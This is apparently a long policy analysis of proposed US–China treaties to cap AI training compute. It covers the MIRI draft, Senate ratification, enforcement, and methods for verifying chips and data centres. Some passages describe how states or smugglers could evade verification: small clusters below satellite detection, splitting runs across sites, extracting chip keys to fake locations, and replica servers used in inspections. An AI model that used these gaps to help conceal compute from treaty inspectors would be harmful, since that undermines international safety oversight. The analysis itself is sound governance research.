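Senate approval of a treaty on AI chips might be slow and conditional, as it was for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate consented to that convention in 1997, four years after the United States had signed it, and attached a long list of conditions. The 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Scher and colleagues modelled their proposed challenge inspections, which investigate suspicions about a particular site, on the convention's. No party to the convention requested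 such an inspection in its first 25 years. If Congress reserved a similar right of refusal for data centres, China would probably do so too, and the most worrying sites would be the hardest to inspect.

The Senate would also have to let Chinese officials examine American companies' training code. Scher and colleagues conceded that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and would risk exposing sensitive information. They wrote that neither government was yet worried enough to agree to it. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 suggests that they are now somewhat more worried, but neither has publicly offered to limit compute.

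### What China would gain and give up

The MIRI draft would make China an equal partner, with half the votes on the Executive Council. It would also presume approval for chip sales between members, in effect replacing American restrictions with monitored trade. In return, China would have to stop training larger models while still behind the United States, and let American inspectors into its data centres.

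Belfield thinks an International AI Agency would more likely begin without China. He cites hostility between China and the United States, Chinese resentment of American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. China could later get advanced chips if it met safeguards written by its rivals. An agreement without China would be easier to start, but it would leave out the main competitor of the United States.

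Smuggled chips would complicate any deal. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The owners would have to declare chips obtained in breach of American law, and would presumably want immunity from prosecution first. Local officials might also protect a data centre that brought jobs and prestige to their region, even if the Chinese government wanted to comply.

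Other countries would have less say than the United States or China. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed, so the two powers could change every member's obligations without a vote. The Council could admit more states but would not have to. Baker worries about legitimacy, and this would be an unusually severe case of that problem.

### Keeping up with better algorithms

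A fixed compute threshold would soon become too high. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

To give the same protection, the limit on unregistered clusters would also have to shrink, from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Governments would then have to register individual chips, and eventually ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven.

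The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the thresholds useful. It would be hard to tell forbidden work from permitted work in medicine or robotics, which often uses the same methods. An American researcher could also challenge the ban as a violation of free speech. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

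In urgent cases, the head of the Technical Body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, which is much faster than the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. The new limit would then lapse unless both the United States and China approved it. If either country gained from a new algorithm, it could withhold approval and let the limit expire.

### Enforcement against a major power

The Executive Council could order a smaller member to accept more monitoring or surrender chips, and could call for sanctions against it. It would have much less power over its two founders, the United States and China, because it would decide by consensus. Either country could block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection on its territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

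The remaining option is for one power to act against the other. If a party had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would let it sabotage the project, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but a state that had just broken the agreement might not keep that promise, and both powers have nuclear weapons.

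The legal basis for such attacks is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and many governments reject strikes against dangers that are not imminent. The Charter prevails over other treaties, and countries outside the agreement would not have consented to its terms.

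The disputes procedure would be too slow to stop a determined breach. By the draft's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the banned threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and, at the same speed, reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The agreement would therefore depend on inspectors and equipment already inside the data centre.

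Scher and colleagues mention, but leave out of the draft, a pair of kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's registered chips. This would be a much safer penalty than bombing. But each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switches in an unrelated crisis, when hospitals and banks might depend on those chips.

A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, disable or hand over its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, after which it kept its plutonium. However, a government planning to cheat could ignore them, and a cautious government might refuse to join an agreement it could not safely leave.

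Belfield's penalty is milder and more credible, since suppliers would only have to stop selling. It would work against a country that imports its chips, but would do little to the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, or to China if it could make enough of its own.

### What the world would give up

Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing AI, and the Technical Body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. General-purpose models would stop improving, except for any progress the ban failed to prevent. The lost benefits are hard to estimate because they are mostly discoveries and products that don't exist yet. The loss would also grow each year, and the draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have solved safety problems reliably for years and agree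 that their methods would work on superintelligence.

Critics also fear that governments could abuse a system that concentrates computing power and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. However, they are comparing the system with largely unregulated development. The supervised development Belfield proposes might spread power more widely and keep most of the benefits.

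The choice between the two plans therefore depends mainly on whether supervision can make frontier AI safe. If it can, a ban would give up large benefits for little added safety. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, having inspectors approve its training would not prevent the danger.

### Starting with non-binding steps

Scher and colleagues describe a path to their treaty, which they present as hypothetical rather than as a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centre locations, and give notice of very large training runs. They would then test inspection methods while negotiating binding limits, before bringing the full agreement into force.

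Arms control has often started with limited agreements and expanded later. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were difficult to detect, and later treaties limited those too. Early steps on AI chips would let officials find out whether their counterparts report honestly before anything vital depends on it. These steps would also not need a vote in the U.S. Senate.

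The strongest criticism is that a gradual approach may take too long. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that each year's delay puts more chips in more places and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Their monitoring plan also depends on existing models being unable to do much to help create superintelligence, which was their judgement in August 2025. Once models could help more, inspectors would have to check what people used them for as well as what developers trained, which would be far more intrusive.

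Another danger is that governments stop at the first stage. A declaration lets leaders claim progress while giving up little, and practical commitments can be slow to follow, as they have been with Pax Silica. Baker expects earlier non-binding initiatives to shape the form of any later treaty, so a weak definition or a badly chosen threshold could be hard to remove.

Some early steps are unsafe without trust, since sharing even a confidential list of data centres would give a rival's armed forces targets. Research on inspection methods doesn't require that trust, because each government could fund it alone. It would also help governments police chip smuggling, even if no treaty followed.

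## What can be checked about chips and data centres

Governments could study inspection methods before agreeing on any limits, and some of the methods already work. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding hidden chips that already exist, and checking what declared chips are used for. In eight published proposals, they counted fifteen kinds of measure for checking the use of declared chips, eleven for tracking new chips, and eight for finding hidden ones, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI comes to need less compute.

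### Tracking new chips

AI chips are easiest to track during manufacture, because so few plants make and package them. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the packaging plant, and a registry would then list the chip's owner and address. If a plant packaged 100,000 chips and the registry showed 99,400 in data centres, inspectors would know that 600 were broken, in transit or missing.

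BIS has no such registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS create one, and compares ten methods that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could put into practice within about a year.

Tracing a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records is among the least intrusive checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and Nvidia's chips often pass through distributors to many small resellers. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but labour-intensive. Inspections can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over alleged smuggling to China. According to the indictment, non-working replica servers stood in for the missing ones during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to read the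 labels on machines and also test whether the machines run.

Random return requests could be as effective as on-site inspections, without anyone entering the building. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner had diverted 5% of its chips, 60 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

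A trusted server can check a chip's location over the network. It sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

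Researchers have made a basic version of the location check work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry of this size. But the check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It also depends on the chip's secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. They expect the method to need better chip security before rival states could rely on it.

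### Finding chips that already exist

A new registry would miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many chips outsiders can already account for. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to unnamed Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch had identified which data centre housed the chips for only 15% of the total.

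These figures are estimates in H100-equivalents, not counts of physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they come from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports. Nobody has tracked the chips individually. The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The gap between the two ends of that range is equivalent to 300 clusters of 10,000 H100s.

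Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is only a very rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Epoch AI has since located many more sites. Its *Methodology* puts its coverage at 45% of the world's AI compute on 6 November 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. A copy of its database from later that month lists 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of electrical power for computing. Most are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air quality permits. A similar search would be harder in a country that keeps such documents secret.

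Epoch's analysts search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of chips, but they are harder to analyse because they have no obvious fans outside.

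Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. About 10,000 H100s need 10 MW. Four sites are far too few to establish the size below which detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the 10 MW figure rests on a single study, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings inspectors would visit by mistake.

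Detection probably becomes harder below 10 MW because smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where similar equipment appears | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between the other two estimates |
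| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought the number above 10 MW was probably too low.

Electricity records can help reveal secret data centres, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night. Cold stores, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors would still have to visit suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. They consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments might be willing to share it.

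All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining satellite images with inspections and with records from the companies that supply data centres with other specialised equipment.

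Informants may report what images miss. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected in chip smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a penalty as large as Seagate's $300 million, the reward would be $30–90 million. But a small site has fewer employees who could report it, and a government can punish informants much more severely than a smuggler can.

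### How long a hidden cluster would need

Whether a missed site matters depends on how quickly it could be used to break an agreement. An H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where the draft's monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Using 8-bit operations would halve all these times, which explains most of the difference from the shorter times in the discussion of the draft.

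A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It would draw about 1 MW, so the satellite classifier would probably miss it. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the cluster needed to reach that capability in 29 days would shrink at the same rate.

| Years from now | H100s to match a 10²⁶ model of today | H100s to match a 10²⁴ model of today |
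|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 330 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 110 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 37 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 12 |

Satellites could help enforce a limit at today's 10²⁶ level for about two years. They would be inadequate from the start for a limit of 10²⁴. After two years, the necessary cluster would almost fit in a 12-metre shipping container, which can hold about 100 H100-equivalents.

The threefold decline is an average from past research and may not continue. But a cheater could use even fewer chips by waiting longer than 29 days, and could also split the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart mention clusters of 5,000 chips that together carry out one large training run, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

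Reliable tracking of new chips would make it much easier to search for hidden clusters. These clusters could then contain only chips that their owners already had when the agreement began, and those chips would gradually fail or become outdated. Inspectors would still have a difficult search to complete, but they would not have to continue it indefinitely.

### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where chips are, they need to find out whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs its chips' work and inspectors confirm enough of the log to show that the unconfirmed chip time is too short for a violation.

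To rule out a forbidden run, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a large data centre's computing time. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them. Over a year they would have to account for more than 99%, because an operator could spread the run over many small gaps in the accounting.

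Inspectors could rerun a sample of the logged work and compare the results. But the operator would have to hand over its code and data, so both sides would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak this material. Nobody has built one for this purpose. The same AI computation can also give slightly different results each time, which makes it hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from this normal variation or from a false log.

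Measuring a chip's electric current may reveal that it is training a model, without access to the code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a detector using only recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was either idle or running a finished model. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that he had disguised. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden within permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

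Those results are very good, but they come from a single chip and a model of only 168 million parameters. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to dismiss most of them automatically. The method requires an accurate and complete recording of permitted work. If someone corrupts that recording, the detector can miss training without giving any warning.

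Restricting the connections between chips may be simpler. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. They think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would need to check that nobody had added a cable.

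Meters inside the chip could count its operations. H100s already have performance counters, but their designers meant them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that secure mechanisms on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

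Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more people and cameras inside data centres than one signed in ten years. Koopmanschap and Barten would have operators switch off chips if inspectors still couldn't tell what they were doing, which is easy to check but costly for the owner.

### The secrecy objection

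Rerunning a developer's work or posting inspectors inside its data centre raises a problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal too much about the other.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's work without showing it to the inspectors. A device on each cable to the outside world computes a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but it is practically impossible to reconstruct the data from it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.

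The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the agreement's rules without showing them to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one false record. The operator can also watch the line that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else reaches the inspectors.

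This is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret training out through the cables, but it would not directly prevent the training. Someone would still have to guard the site so that nobody carried the results out another way. Cankaya and colleagues leave the secure facility to other researchers.

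Other methods also limit what inspectors learn. A location check can confirm roughly where a chip is without revealing the address, and a sensor that measures a chip's electrical current doesn't read the code it runs. But to check a limit on a country's total compute, inspectors have to learn roughly how much compute it has. Better cryptography won't solve this problem for a government that considers that number a military secret.

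### Whose consent each method needs

A binding agreement helps verification mainly where inspectors need a government's lasting consent. Many useful methods need less than that.

| Whose consent | Methods that exist today | Methods still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Satellite images, sales estimates, public permits, informants | Detection of small sites |
| A company's, as a condition of its export licence | Document checks, on-site and video inspections, checks on customers | Random return requests, location checks, audits of rented compute |
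| A government's, given voluntarily | Electricity records, aerial photographs, invited inspections | A shared chip registry |
| A government's, given by treaty | Permanent inspectors and cameras, short-notice inspections | Network hashes, rerunning work, meters on chips |

Some methods could appear in more than one row. For example, a government could invite permanent inspectors without a treaty, but it would then be free to send them home.

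A binding agreement adds least to the methods in the first row, because any government with satellites can photograph a rival's data centres without one. A treaty could still protect this kind of monitoring. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. Under similar terms, hiding a data centre to impede verification would be a breach, however its chips were used.

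Export licence terms can secure many checks without a treaty because buyers want the next generation of chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a data centre in Malaysia or the UAE to allow location checks and return randomly selected chips, and could refuse further sales if the owner didn't comply. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported chips. American officials would still need the host government's permission to enter a data centre.

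Licence terms are much less useful between the United States and China. They don't cover Chinese-made chips, and owners of smuggled chips have never accepted them. They also give China no way to check American companies, which own most of the world's AI compute. The US government could inspect those companies under its own laws, but China would have to trust the results it reported. Koopmanschap and Barten leave mutual checking out of their analysis.

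Voluntary cooperation could fill part of the gap. The two governments could exchange electricity data or let each other's experts test a current sensor at a few sites. These steps would show whether the methods work outside a laboratory. However, if one government asked about a site the other wanted to keep secret, the other could end the cooperation without breaking any obligation.

Under a treaty with rights of access, the same refusal would be a breach, so the other government could respond immediately, without first proving what was in the building. A legal right doesn't guarantee that inspectors get in, as Iran has shown, but it makes a refusal easier to interpret. That matters when a site with 10,000 H100s can perform more than 10²⁴ operations in three days.
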